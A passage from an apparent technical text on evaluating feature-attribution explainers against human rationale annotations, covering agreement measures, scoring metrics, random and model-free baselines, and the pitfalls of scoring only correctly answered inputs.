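where *p*ₒ is the share of words on which two annotators make the same decision and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each marked the same number of words at random. Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 100-word review and have 15 in common. They make the same decision on 90 words, the 15 that both marked and the 75 that neither did, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the words. Kappa is then 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69.

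DeYoung and colleagues report kappa for six of the seven ERASER datasets, along with token F1, a measure of overlap explained below. They omit the seventh, a set of clinical trial reports, because only one professional marked each document.

| Dataset and task | Kappa | Token F1 | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 |
| CoS-E: multiple-choice common-sense questions | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 |
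| Film reviews: sentiment | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences to answer | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 |
| e-SNLI: relation between two sentences | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 |
| FEVER: checking claims against source texts | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 |

These figures are probably too high to use as a reference level. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own. For the other three datasets, members of the research team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing ones, and the FEVER sample had only 24 documents. Scoring each annotator against only the other annotators, with the same measure used for the explainer, gives a fairer figure.

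Agreement can be much lower where the task is a matter of opinion. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers two collections of offensive posts. In the English one, HateXplain, the overlap between annotators' marks (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked) averages 0.35. In the Portuguese one, which two experts marked, it is 0.67.

Datasets usually reduce such disagreement to a majority vote. One English post that Muscato and colleagues discuss insults people who favour immigration and refugees. The first annotator marked six words, the second eight and the third five. Nine words have at least one mark, six have at least two, and four have all three. The majority vote keeps six words, the same six the first annotator marked. It drops "idiot" and "refugees", which the second annotator marked. That annotator had labelled the post offensive,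 while the other two labelled it hate speech, so the dropped words were evidence for a different label.

Alternatives to a majority vote include the union, which keeps all nine words, and a soft annotation, which gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, here 1, 2/3 or 1/3. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers to make their attention (the weights a network computes when it combines information from different words) follow either the majority vote or one of these alternatives. They conclude that measures of agreement benefit from the softer versions.

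Their figures support this more for one dataset than the other. With one of the two training methods, the best soft version raised average precision on the English posts from 0.753 to 0.798. On the Portuguese comments, the majority vote did better, at 0.831 against 0.814. Soft marks might help most where people disagree most, but two datasets and a single random seed can't establish that. The soft versions also used the spread of labels for training, so the marks may not explain the whole difference.

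An evaluator who only wants to test explainers can preserve the disagreement more simply by scoring the explanation against each annotator separately and reporting the average and the range. Chiang and Lee kept only the highest of the three scores for each sentence. This avoids penalizing an explanation that matches only one annotator, but it also raises scores because each explanation has three chances to match an annotator.

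### Turning importances into a score

Eight content words from the Larkfield review show how the measures differ. The annotator marked the phrases "the cast is wonderful" and "I left smiling", which contain four of the eight words. The importance scores are again invented.

| Rank | Word | Importance | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wonderful | 0.29 | yes |
| 2 | smiling | 0.14 | yes |
| 3 | Larkfield | 0.06 | no |
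| 4 | cast | 0.05 | yes |
| 5 | film | 0.03 | no |
| 6 | left | 0.02 | yes |
| 7 | plot | 0.01 | no |
| 8 | thin | 0 | no |

The importance of "thin" was negative, and is zero here because the marks have no direction.

Let *h* be the number of marked words, *k* the number of top-ranked words that the evaluator selects, and *t* the number of selected words that are also marked. With *k* = 3, the evaluator selects "wonderful", "smiling" and "Larkfield", so *t* = 2.

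| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | *t*/*k* | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | *t*/*h* | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Token F1 | 2*t*/(*k* + *h*) | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | *t*/(*k* + *h* − *t*) | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Rank accuracy | *t*/*h*, with *k* set equal to *h* | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Average precision | mean of the precision at the rank of each marked word | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6)/4 = 0.85 |
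| Pointing game | 1 if the top-ranked word is marked, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Mass accuracy | importance of the marked words divided by total importance | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 |

The same explanation gets anything from 0.40 to 1, so a score means little without the name of the measure.

Token F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Intersection over union (IoU) uses the same three counts and always equals F1/(2 − F1), so for a single input the two measures rank explanations in the same order. ERASER's similarly named IOU-F1 is a different measure that compares whole phrases. A reported phrase counts as a match if its IoU with some marked phrase exceeds 0.5. "Left smiling" matches "I left smiling" because two of the three words overlap, but "smiling" alone doesn't. An explanation made up of "wonderful" and "smiling" would therefore score zero.

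Explainers that spread importance over neighbouring words do better on measures that score phrases. Brinner and Zarrieß compared several explainers on the film reviews, including their earlier explainer MaRC, which lets each word's importance influence its neighbours. MaRC and a method based on Shapley values (the averaging idea behind SHAP) had nearly the same token F1, at 0.423 and 0.426. On a phrase measure similar to ERASER's, MaRC scored much higher, with 0.118 against 0.020.

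Average precision does not require choosing *k*. It is higher when an explainer ranks marked words above unmarked ones, and it is the usual way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve, which ERASER and most later work report as AUPRC. The pointing game checks only whether the top-ranked feature is marked, so an explanation can pass even if the rest of its ranking is poor, and the result shows fairly little about any one explanation.

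Arras and colleagues introduced mass accuracy and rank accuracy for images. Mass accuracy depends on the size of the importances, so an evaluator can raise it without improving the explanation. In the Larkfield example, squaring every importance raises mass accuracy from 0.83 to 0.96 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so rank accuracy stays at 0.75. Before comparing two explainers on mass accuracy, the evaluator should check that both sets of importances were processed in the same way.

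Arras and colleagues object to IoU for images because it rewards an explanation for filling the whole outline, although a network may need only part of the object. They present both of their measures as free of this fault, but the claim is more convincing for mass accuracy than for rank accuracy. If a network recognises a dog by its head, an explanation with all its importance on the head gets a mass accuracy of 1. Rank accuracy selects the most important pixels, as many as the outline contains. Once the pixels of the head run out, it selects pixels with almost no importance, which may lie outside the outline and lower the score.

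The size of an explanation can strongly affect its score, as results from Stalder and colleagues show. On 210 photographs with outlined objects, marking the entire image as the explanation for one network's outputs gets an IoU of 0.337, while Grad-CAM, a widely used explainer, gets 0.288. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which the explanation and the outline agree, instead favours small explanations. Marking nothing scores 66.3%, because most pixels lie outside the outlines, while the explainer with the highest IoU scores only 59.6%.

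The best choice of measure depends on the faults of the marks.

| Fault of the marks | Measure that suffers least |
|---|---|
| Annotators marked only part of the evidence | Recall, with the same *k* for every explainer |
| Marks cover whole sentences or objects | Precision at a small *k*, mass accuracy or the pointing game |
| Annotators disagree about where phrases begin and end | Average precision or token F1 on single words |

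Recall counts only marked words, so selecting evidence that annotators left out doesn't lower an explanation's score. The evaluator has to fix *k*, though, because selecting every word would give a recall of 1. None of these measures helps when the marks leave out something the network used, such as the train tracks.

### How many features to select

Token F1 and IoU require the evaluator to pick *k*, and the choice can determine which explainer scores higher. Suppose a second explainer ranks the words of the review as "Larkfield", "wonderful", "smiling", "cast", "left", followed by the remaining words.

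| Words selected | Token F1, first explainer | Token F1, second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The second explainer ranks the studio's name first, followed by all four marked words. Whether this ranking is better or worse depends on how many words a reader would see.

Researchers commonly set *k* to the average number of marked words in the dataset. Attanasio and colleagues build this rule into their toolkit, but note that a score with a single threshold ignores the ranking of the words. The rule also penalises correct explanations of texts with more or fewer marked words than average. If the average is six and a review has two marked words, an explainer that ranks those two first still has to select four more, so its F1 can't exceed 0.5. If the review has twelve marked words, the limit is 0.67.

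Setting *k* for each text to the number of words marked in it removes this limit. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal to rank accuracy. However, this takes the length of the explanation from the annotation, which won't be available when the explainer is in use. That doesn't matter for comparing explainers, since they all use the same *k* for each text.

Brinner and Zarrieß report the score with this choice of *k* and also as an average over 19 selection sizes, from 5% to 95% of the text. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice but narrows the range of scores, since even a perfect ranking scores badly when it has to select 95% of the words. On the film reviews, random importances score 0.326 on the average and a model trained on human marks scores 0.514, a gap of 0.19. With *k* set to the number of marked words, they score 0.312 and 0.626, a gap of 0.31.

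### Random importances

A score of 0.5 could be excellent or worse than chance, depending on how much of the text annotators marked. The easiest way to find the chance score is to assign random importances and score them in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues did this for average precision, using classifiers built on BERT. They tested the gradient, attention and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

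| Dataset | Random | Gradient | LIME | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.417 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.235 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.606 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.395 |

LIME agrees with people slightly better than chance on the film reviews but worse than chance on CoS-E. Without the random column, it would appear to agree with them almost twice as well on CoS-E as on the reviews.

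The evaluator has to compute the random score with the same texts, marks and code as the explainers' scores, because it is hard to guess and copying it from another paper isn't safe. In CoS-E, annotators marked about 27% of the text, but random importances score 0.594. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a random score of 0.259, while Brinner and Zarrieß report 0.316.

Published comparisons still omit the score that random explanations would get. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer toolkit, compares eight explainers on the film reviews. Seven have an average precision between 0.245 and 0.256, and SHAP reaches 0.290. The table has no random score, so it doesn't show whether the seven did better than chance. The differences among the seven are also too small to base a choice on.

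An explainer's score can be judged against the scores for random importances and human agreement. On the film reviews, with *k* set to the number of marked words, Brinner and Zarrieß report a token F1 of 0.312 for random importances, 0.369 for LIME and 0.426 for the method based on Shapley values. Human annotators reached 0.799 in ERASER. The Shapley method therefore covers (0.426 − 0.312)/(0.799 − 0.312), or about 23%, of the distance from chance to human agreement, and LIME covers 12%. The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because the human figure is inflated. The model trained directly on human marks scores 0.626, or 64% of the distance, so explainers of a classifier miss most of what makes human marks predictable.

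### Rules that ignore the model

Random importance scores are an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline uses information about the task but not about the model. This could be a published list of positive and negative words for sentiment, or the centre of the image or an edge filter for photographs.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared sixteen explainers with baselines of this kind. They generated images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing one or two four-block shapes, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background, and trained networks to classify the images by their shapes. In one task, a network had to tell a T-shape from an L-shape when either could appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. Because the researchers had drawn the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels carried information about the class without using human annotators.

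One of their measures is rank accuracy under another name, computed on the absolute values of the importances. The other uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance would have to move to end up on the shape. To get the score, it divides this distance by the longest distance between two pixels and subtracts the result from 1. Unlike the measures in the table above, it gives partial credit for importance close to the shape.

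The four baselines, none of which used a network, were random importances, the image's own pixel values and two edge filters, which respond to sharp changes in brightness. Clark and colleagues conclude that popular explainers often fail to do significantly better than random importances or edge detection. The clearest case was on backgrounds of smoothed noise, where one of the edge filters, the Laplace filter, beat nearly all the explainers on the task with moving shapes and on another where the class depended on a combination of two shapes. The filter probably did so well because the shapes have many sharp edges and smoothed noise has few.

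This result shows that a high score can come from the image alone, but it is weaker evidence that the explainers were wrong. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values. A network can use background pixels next to a shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. Those pixels then affect the output, although on their own they carry no information about the class. Clark and colleagues count importance assigned to them as an error, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically connected to the class. Someone who wants to know what the network relied on would count it as correct. The known shapes therefore have the same limitation as human marks. Clark and colleagues also note that a network may use only some of the pixels in a shape.

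### The same explainer on a network with random weights

A word list tests whether some rule could match the human marks without using the model. To test whether a particular explainer does this, the evaluator gives the network random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and scores the new explanations against the same marks.

The inputs, the explainer's settings and the explained class should be the same for the trained and randomised networks. If the evaluator instead explained the randomised network's own predicted label, the two explanations would often concern different outputs. Random weights differ from draw to draw, so an average over several draws is more reliable than a single draw.

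Suppose an explainer reaches an average precision of 0.43 on the trained network and 0.41 on the randomised ones, while random importances score 0.31. The explainer beats chance by 0.12, but 0.10 of that comes from the explainer's formula, the network's architecture or the texts themselves, and only 0.02 depends on what the network learned.

In one variant, the evaluator retrains the network on the same inputs with shuffled labels, so the network learns from realistic data but can't learn which features go with which class. This is slower than randomizing the weights, but the resulting network is more like a real one.

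Arras and colleagues call such tests an auxiliary check, because the tests introduce a model other than the one in use and don't assess the explanation of any real prediction. The objection is fair. If agreement with people drops sharply when the weights are random, training made the explanations more like the human marks, but the explanations may still be wrong about what the trained network relied on.

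## Restricting the test to cases the model gets right

Even with complete marks and a sensible measure, evaluators have to decide which inputs to score. Many compute agreement only on inputs where the model's predicted label matches the gold label. This correct-only filter is easy to apply because datasets with human rationales normally include gold labels.

Some evaluators test only the cases the model gets right because annotators justified the gold label, so their marks can't be used to judge an explanation of another label. This reasoning is correct. Others assume that a model with the right answer reached it by using the evidence people marked. That doesn't follow, but evaluators would need it to be true to treat agreement with the annotations as a sign of faithfulness.

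### The marks justify one label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) scored two explainers of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and is right about 73% of the time. Their measures, including the pointing game and IoU, compare each explanation with a box that people had drawn around the object named by the gold label. They left out misclassified photographs because the boxes are drawn for the gold labels.

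Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, the gold label is "dog", and the network answers "sofa". A faithful explanation of that answer highlights the sofa and misses the box around the dog. A classifier that wrongly calls the Larkfield review negative may have relied on "plot" and "thin", which the annotator left unmarked because they count against the gold label. Faithful explanations get a low score in both cases because the annotators marked evidence for the gold label, not for the model's answer. With only two labels, the signs of the importances are also reversed, because evidence for one label is evidence against the other.

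Human annotations mark evidence for the gold label, so it makes no sense to compare them with an explanation of a wrong answer. But an evaluator can avoid this mismatch without dropping any inputs, by explaining the gold label on all of them. Making the labels match also doesn't show what the model used. When the network correctly answers "dog", the annotator's box and the explanation concern the same label, but the network may still have relied on the lead or the lawn.

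### A correct answer can rest on a shortcut

The stronger defence of the filter is that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale", which DFKI's online catalogue calls the "central assumption" of tests against annotated data. The catalogue accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, who reject this assumption when people made the annotations, because they see no reason to expect a model's rationale to match a human one.

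A model that uses a shortcut will often be right, because the shortcut predicts the label. Most networks were more than 95% accurate on the altered bird photographs from Zhou and colleagues, although the labels had nothing to do with the birds. Restricting the test to correctly classified images would therefore keep nearly all of them.

The filter can still help if the model is right less often when it uses a shortcut. In the earlier example, a classifier relies on the marked words in 70% of reviews and on the studio's name in the other 30%. Suppose it is right on 95% of the reviews where it uses the marked words and on 80% of those where it uses the name. Out of 1,000 reviews, the filter keeps 665 of the 700 and 240 of the 300. This raises the share of reviews where the classifier used the marked words from 70% to 73.5% (665 of 905).

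In general, let *q* be the share of inputs on which the model uses the marked features, *c* its accuracy on those inputs, and *d* its accuracy on the rest. After filtering, the share that rests on the marked features is

*qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of inputs that rest on the marked features for each one that doesn't. Filtering multiplies the odds by *c*/*d*:

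odds after filtering = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *c*/*d*.

If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of input, *c*/*d* is 1 and the filter changes nothing. If the shortcut is the more reliable guide, the filter makes matters worse. That can easily happen in the X-ray example, where a printed timestamp is much easier to detect than a faint tumour. With *q* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.95, the results are:

| Accuracy with the shortcut | Share of reviews kept | Kept reviews that rest on the marked words |
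|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 73.5% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 99% | 96.2% | 69.1% |

The top row is close to the best the filter can do here. With two equally common labels, random guessing is right half the time, and a useful shortcut is right more often than that. Even if the classifier were always right when it used the marked words, the share of such cases after filtering could not exceed 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15), or about 82%. With four possible answers, guessing is right a quarter of the time, and the limit rises to about 90%.

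These limits apply when the test data resemble the training data. An evaluator who suspects the model relies on the studio's name could choose test reviews in which the name points to the wrong label. If accuracy with the shortcut fell to 10%, the filter would raise the share to 96%. So the filter works well when the evaluator knows the shortcut and has built the test against it, but most evaluators use the filter because they don't know the shortcuts.

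An evaluator usually knows only the model's overall accuracy, but that is enough to bound the filter's effect. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so the filter removes fewer cases and can change the result less. In the main example, the classifier is wrong on 9.5% of reviews, and the filter removes these. If all of them rested on the shortcut, the share of reviews resting on the marked words would rise from 70% to 77% (0.70/0.905). If all of them rested on the marked words, it would fall to 67%.

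The filter also leaves the explainers ranked in the wrong order. It raises the faithful explainer's agreement score from 0.70 to 0.73, but the list of sentiment words still scores 1.00.

### A reading test without the questions

Ju and colleagues directly tested whether the model's correct answers depend on something any human reader would need. They used RACE, a multiple-choice reading comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and several options. In one item, the passage is about noisy appliances, and the question asks for the author's attitude to certain industry awards. The options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent".

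They trained a BERT model on complete items, and it answered 65.7% of the test items correctly. Without retraining the model, they then replaced every question with an empty string and checked whether its answers changed.

| Items | Answers that stayed the same without the question |
|---|---|
| All | 64.0% |
| Answered correctly at first | 68.4% |
| Answered wrongly at first | 55.4% |

Since 68.4% of 65.7% is about 45%, the model got at least 45% of all items right without knowing the question. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

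An annotator marks the sentences that answer the question, so the marks depend on the question. Removing the question changed 36.0% of the model's answers overall and 31.6% of its correct ones, so most of its answers did not depend on the question. By this measure, keeping only the correct answers leaves a sample in which the model behaves slightly less like a person.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the question. With four options, some answers will stay the same by luck. Sometimes only one option fits the passage, so a person could also pick it without the question. The model may also have used the question when it was there and relied on other cues when it wasn't. Confidence could also explain the gap between 68.4% and 55.4%, because models tend to be more confident when they are right, and confident answers are harder to change by altering the input in any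 way.

Luck can't explain most of the result, though, because in most of the unchanged cases, removing the question lowered the probability of the chosen answer by less than 0.1. These percentages describe one model from 2021, and BERT is small by current standards, so they don't predict how often a current language model would keep its answer. But they show that an evaluator can't infer from a correct answer that the question mattered.

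### When a correct answer is good evidence

The assumption about reasoning is much safer in CLEVR-XAI, a test that Arras and colleagues built from computer-generated scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten solid objects on a plain grey surface. Each object has a random position and one of eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials, also chosen at random. The network gets an image and a question, and chooses one of 28 answers.

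The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about one property of one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene also supplies the object's exact outline, so nobody has to mark it. The dataset also has 100,000 complex questions, which involve comparing objects, counting them or finding one by its position relative to another.

This design leaves few shortcuts, because the background carries no information and the colour of one object doesn't predict the colour of the next. A network that didn't use the object in question would get its colour right one time in eight. The network that Arras and colleagues tested answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

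Suppose it did equally well on the questions about colour, and that each answer either rests on the object and is right, or is a guess. If *q* is the share that rests on the object, then

*q* + (1 − *q*)/8 = 0.982,

which gives *q* = 0.979. Among the correct answers the share is 0.979/0.982, or 99.7%. Correctness is strong evidence here because almost nothing except the object predicts the answer. Film reviews, X-rays and ordinary photographs don't offer that guarantee, so an evaluator who works with them can't cite CLEVR-XAI in defence of the filter.

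Arras and colleagues checked their assumption by scoring the questions about colour separately, because only the object itself shows its colour. On these questions, the three best explainers scored within 0.02 of their results on all simple questions. The researchers take this to show that the network focuses mainly on the object whatever the question. This is plausible, but the dataset's design is better evidence for it than the scores, which come from the explainers under test. The researchers also concede that the network could recognise an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the outline.

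Even with these controls, a correct answer doesn't show that the network used *only* the marked object. On correctly answered simple questions, Integrated Gradients places 71% of its importance on the object in question and 97% on objects of some kind. For LRP the figures are 85% and 96%. Most of the importance that misses the right object therefore lands on other objects. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", the network has to distinguish it from everything else in the scene, so some of that importance may be accurate, even though scoring against the outline treats all of it as error.

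Arras and colleagues kept only correct answers to avoid "noise" from false predictions. Mismatched labels are hardly a problem in their test, because each outline depends on the question, not the answer. If the network calls the cyan sphere blue, a faithful explanation of "blue" may well highlight the sphere. Wrong answers would therefore have been worth scoring, but they report no scores for them.

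Leaving out the questions the model gets wrong makes little difference to the averages, because they make up only 1.8% of the simple questions. LRP has a mass accuracy of 0.85 on the correct answers. Its overall average would still have been 0.83 if it had placed no importance on the right object whenever the model was wrong. But the model gets about 700 of the 39,761 simple questions wrong, which is enough to test whether explanations of wrong answers are noise.

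From the complex questions, Arras and colleagues also dropped all those that involve counting, because the network's accuracy on some of these was as low as 72%. They dropped questions about whether an object exists when the right answer is "no", because no object in the scene matches the question, so even a correct answer has no outline to compare the explanation with.

### Keeping only confident answers

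Some evaluators filter more strictly. According to the DFKI catalogue, Fan and colleagues recommended in 2022 using only inputs on which the model is both correct and sufficiently confident. This is meant to separate the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the model.

The catalogue lists their work among tests that use backdoor triggers. In such a test, researchers train a model to give a chosen answer whenever a planted pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, is present. If the model gives that answer with high confidence, and a different one without the pattern, it almost certainly responded to the pattern. The advice is sound in that setting. When a test uses human annotations instead, nobody has planted the cause, and the model may be confident because of a shortcut.

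The formula above also covers confidence if *c* and *d* are the shares of answers that are both correct and confident. Suppose the classifier is correct and confident on 60% of the reviews where it uses the marked words, and on 70% of those where it uses the studio's name, because the name is a simple, unambiguous cue. Out of 1,000 reviews, the filter then keeps 420 that rest on the marked words and 210 that rest on the name, so the share that rests on the marked words falls from 70% to 67%. Whether a confidence threshold helps depends on which kind of evidence makes the model more confident.

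In CLEVR-XAI, where shortcuts are scarce, agreement rose with the network's confidence. Arras and colleagues kept only the correct answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999 and, separately, only the questions about large objects. The table gives the average mass accuracy of six explainers.

| Explainer | All correct answers | Very confident correct answers | Correct answers about large objects |
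|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

These figures are close to the best case, because Arras and colleagues chose each explainer's settings to give the highest agreement on the simple questions that the model answered correctly. With a black reference image, for example, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27.

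Arras and colleagues suggest that when the network is less certain, the importance spreads over several objects. If the network's output really did depend on several objects in those cases, the lower scores came from the network's behaviour rather than from errors in the explanations. LRP's gain from 0.85 to 0.90 therefore doesn't show that it explains confident answers more accurately. Arras and colleagues conclude that agreement reflects the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the explainer.

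The choice of questions also affects the ranking. Across all correct answers, the plain gradient scores 0.49, far behind Integrated Gradients at 0.71. On large objects it scores 0.82, slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.80, and it also overtakes Guided Backprop. Large objects make for easier questions, but that is only part of the reason, since a larger outline also catches more stray importance. Even so, an evaluator who kept only the easy questions would have recommended a different explainer.

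### What the filter throws away

Scoring explanations only on inputs the model gets right makes the test easier. These inputs tend to be clearer and more typical than the ones it gets wrong, and explanations of them may match people's annotations more easily. The score then describes how the explainer performs on routine cases. Developers often want explanations because a model has made a mistake, but the test leaves those cases out.

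The restriction distorts comparisons between models more. Suppose a dataset has 600 easy texts and 400 hard ones, and an explainer's agreement with the human annotations is 0.8 on easy texts and 0.5 on hard ones, whichever model it explains. Models A and B both get all the easy texts right, but A gets 300 of the hard ones right and B gets 100.

| Model | Texts kept | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
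| A | 900 | (600 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.5)/900 = 0.70 |
| B | 700 | (600 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5)/700 = 0.76 |

The weaker model's explanations seem better only because the filter removed more of its hard texts. Scoring both models on the texts that both get right fixes this. If A also gets right the 100 hard texts that B gets right, the shared set has 700 texts and both models score 0.76.

The set of inputs that every model gets right shrinks as the number of models grows. Five models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would all be right on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the inputs. In practice, models tend to fail on the same inputs, so the loss is usually smaller, but the remaining texts are the easiest in the dataset. The evaluator should therefore report the result as a fair comparison on easy texts. These problems don't arise when the evaluator compares several explainers of a single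 model, because all of them are scored on the same filtered inputs.

The filter also removes cases where the model used the marked evidence but still got the answer wrong. In the film-review example, it discards 35 reviews on which the classifier used the marked words and 60 on which it used the studio's name, so 37% of the discarded reviews are the kind the evaluator wanted to keep.

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, found signs of this in six open-weight language models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The models answered questions from a supplied text. For HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require combining facts from several sentences, annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. The researchers took the model's attention as it produced the first word of its answer, averaged it over the words of each sentence, and compared that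 with the average for the whole text.

In the deeper layers, the marked sentences received far more attention than the rest, even when the answer was wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, when a marked sentence was paired with an unmarked one, the marked sentence received more attention about 91% of the time. That figure covers both right and wrong answers, and the model gave the expected answer only 59% of the time.

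One of their examples asks which team the footballer Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup final. The text states that Lunde came on as a late substitute when Bayern lost the final to FC Porto. The model answered "FC Porto". It most likely found the right sentence but picked the wrong name from it. If so, a faithful explanation would highlight that sentence and agree with the annotators, but a filter that keeps only correct answers would discard this case.

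High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The researchers also put markers around the sentences that received the most attention and told the model they were important. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model then gave the expected answer on 68.5% of the questions, up from 58.9%. Marking the entire text as important raised the figure only to 60.7%, so most of the gain came from picking out particular sentences. If the model had already made full use of those sentences, marking them should have helped less. Some of the wrong answers probably occurred because the evidence received attention but had too little influence on the answer.

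### Explaining the gold label on every input

An evaluator can avoid mismatched labels and still keep all the inputs by explaining the gold label on each one. This changes the explanations only for inputs the model gets wrong, where they now show what raised or lowered the score of the correct label, even though the model chose another.

Suppose a classifier gives the Larkfield review a probability of 0.40 for "positive" and therefore predicts "negative". Without "wonderful" the probability drops to 0.15, so the word has an importance of +0.25 for the gold label. The praise counted towards "positive", but something else outweighed it. Comparing this explanation with the annotator's marks is sensible because both give reasons for "positive".

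The method tests explanations of an answer the model didn't give, but people who use the system will mostly see explanations of its actual answer. An explainer might explain the gold label well and the predicted label badly. The evaluator could detect that only with human annotations for the predicted label, which almost no dataset contains.

Explaining the gold label also doesn't suit every explanation method. Attention weights are the same whichever label the evaluator wants to explain. If the evaluator asks a language model to justify the gold answer after it gave a different one, the justification may have little to do with what produced the model's own answer.

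Having many labels can also cause a numerical problem. If the gold label has a probability of 0.0001, deleting a word can't lower that probability by more than 0.0001, and measures that divide by the total importance may then mostly reflect noise. Computing importance from the label's raw score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, reduces the problem, and Arras and colleagues use this raw score.

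### Reporting right and wrong answers separately

Explaining the gold label combines well with separate scores for correct and wrong answers. If the faithful and noisy explainers from the film-review example behave the same way on right and wrong answers, and the evaluator ignores signs, the agreement scores are:

| Explainer | All reviews | Correct answers (90.5% of reviews) | Wrong answers (9.5%) |
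|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Noisy | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Word list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who reported only the correct answers would rank the word list first and miss the reason to doubt that ranking, which is in the last column. The other two methods score much lower when the classifier is wrong. The word list scores the same either way, as expected of a method that never uses the classifier.

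A drop in an explainer's score on the model's wrong answers suggests that the explainer is faithful but doesn't prove it. The score may fall only because those texts are harder or because annotators marked them less consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined explainer, which highlights content words only when the model is right, would also show a drop. Conversely, a faithful explainer shows no drop if the model uses the marked evidence equally often on right and wrong answers. Scoring a rule that ignores the model, such as the word list, on both groups shows how much of the drop comes from the texts.

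If a model labels 100 annotated sentences with 90% accuracy, only ten answers are wrong. Their average agreement score will be very uncertain, which limits any comparison with the correct answers. One solution is to sample correct and wrong answers in equal numbers. Nguyen and colleagues did this at several levels of confidence for a user study that also needed misclassified images. They then estimated results for the full dataset by weighting each group by its frequency there. An evaluator can do the same with agreement scores if the explained class is the gold label.

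A reader can interpret the filtered score only if the evaluator also reports how many inputs the filter kept, which label the explanations are for and what confidence threshold applied, if any. An agreement of 0.73 describes nearly the whole dataset if the filter kept 98% of the inputs. Chiang and Lee's classifier for common-sense questions was right on only 48.5% of them, so the same score after filtering would describe less than half the dataset, and probably the easier inputs.

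Checking whether the model's answer is correct is a poor way to select inputs on which it used the evidence annotators marked. That use can be measured more directly, for example by deleting the marked words and seeing whether the output changes.

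## Scoring positive and negative importances against annotations without a direction

An annotator who marks "superb" in a film review records that the word matters, but not in which direction. Many explainers give each word a positive or negative importance, so the evaluator has to decide what to do with the negative values before comparing the explanation with the annotations. This decision can change which explainer scores higher.

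### What a sign means

A positive importance means that a feature raised the score of the explained class compared with some alternative, such as the feature being absent. The sign has no meaning until the evaluator has fixed both the class and the alternative.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used simulated data to study how much the choice of reference value matters. One of their inputs has an average value of 2 and adds exactly its own value to the outcome. Suppose the input is 1.5 and the network has learned this relationship perfectly. With a reference value of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the input an importance of +1.5, because the outcome is 1.5 higher than it would be with zero. With the average as the reference, the importance is −0.5. Both signs are correct, because each importance compares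 the input with a different reference. Similarly, the word "decent" may raise the score of "positive" compared with a blank, but lower it compared with a typical word of praise.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) interprets a negative importance as a contribution to the other classes. Whether such contributions show up depends on which score the explainer explains. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets a network's weights by hand so that the network counts the pixels of several colours and names the most common one. If one of the colours is red, the raw score for "red" is the number of red pixels. A blue pixel doesn't affect that number, so its importance should be zero. The network then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each blue pixel lowers the probability of "red", so it should have a negative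 importance for that probability.

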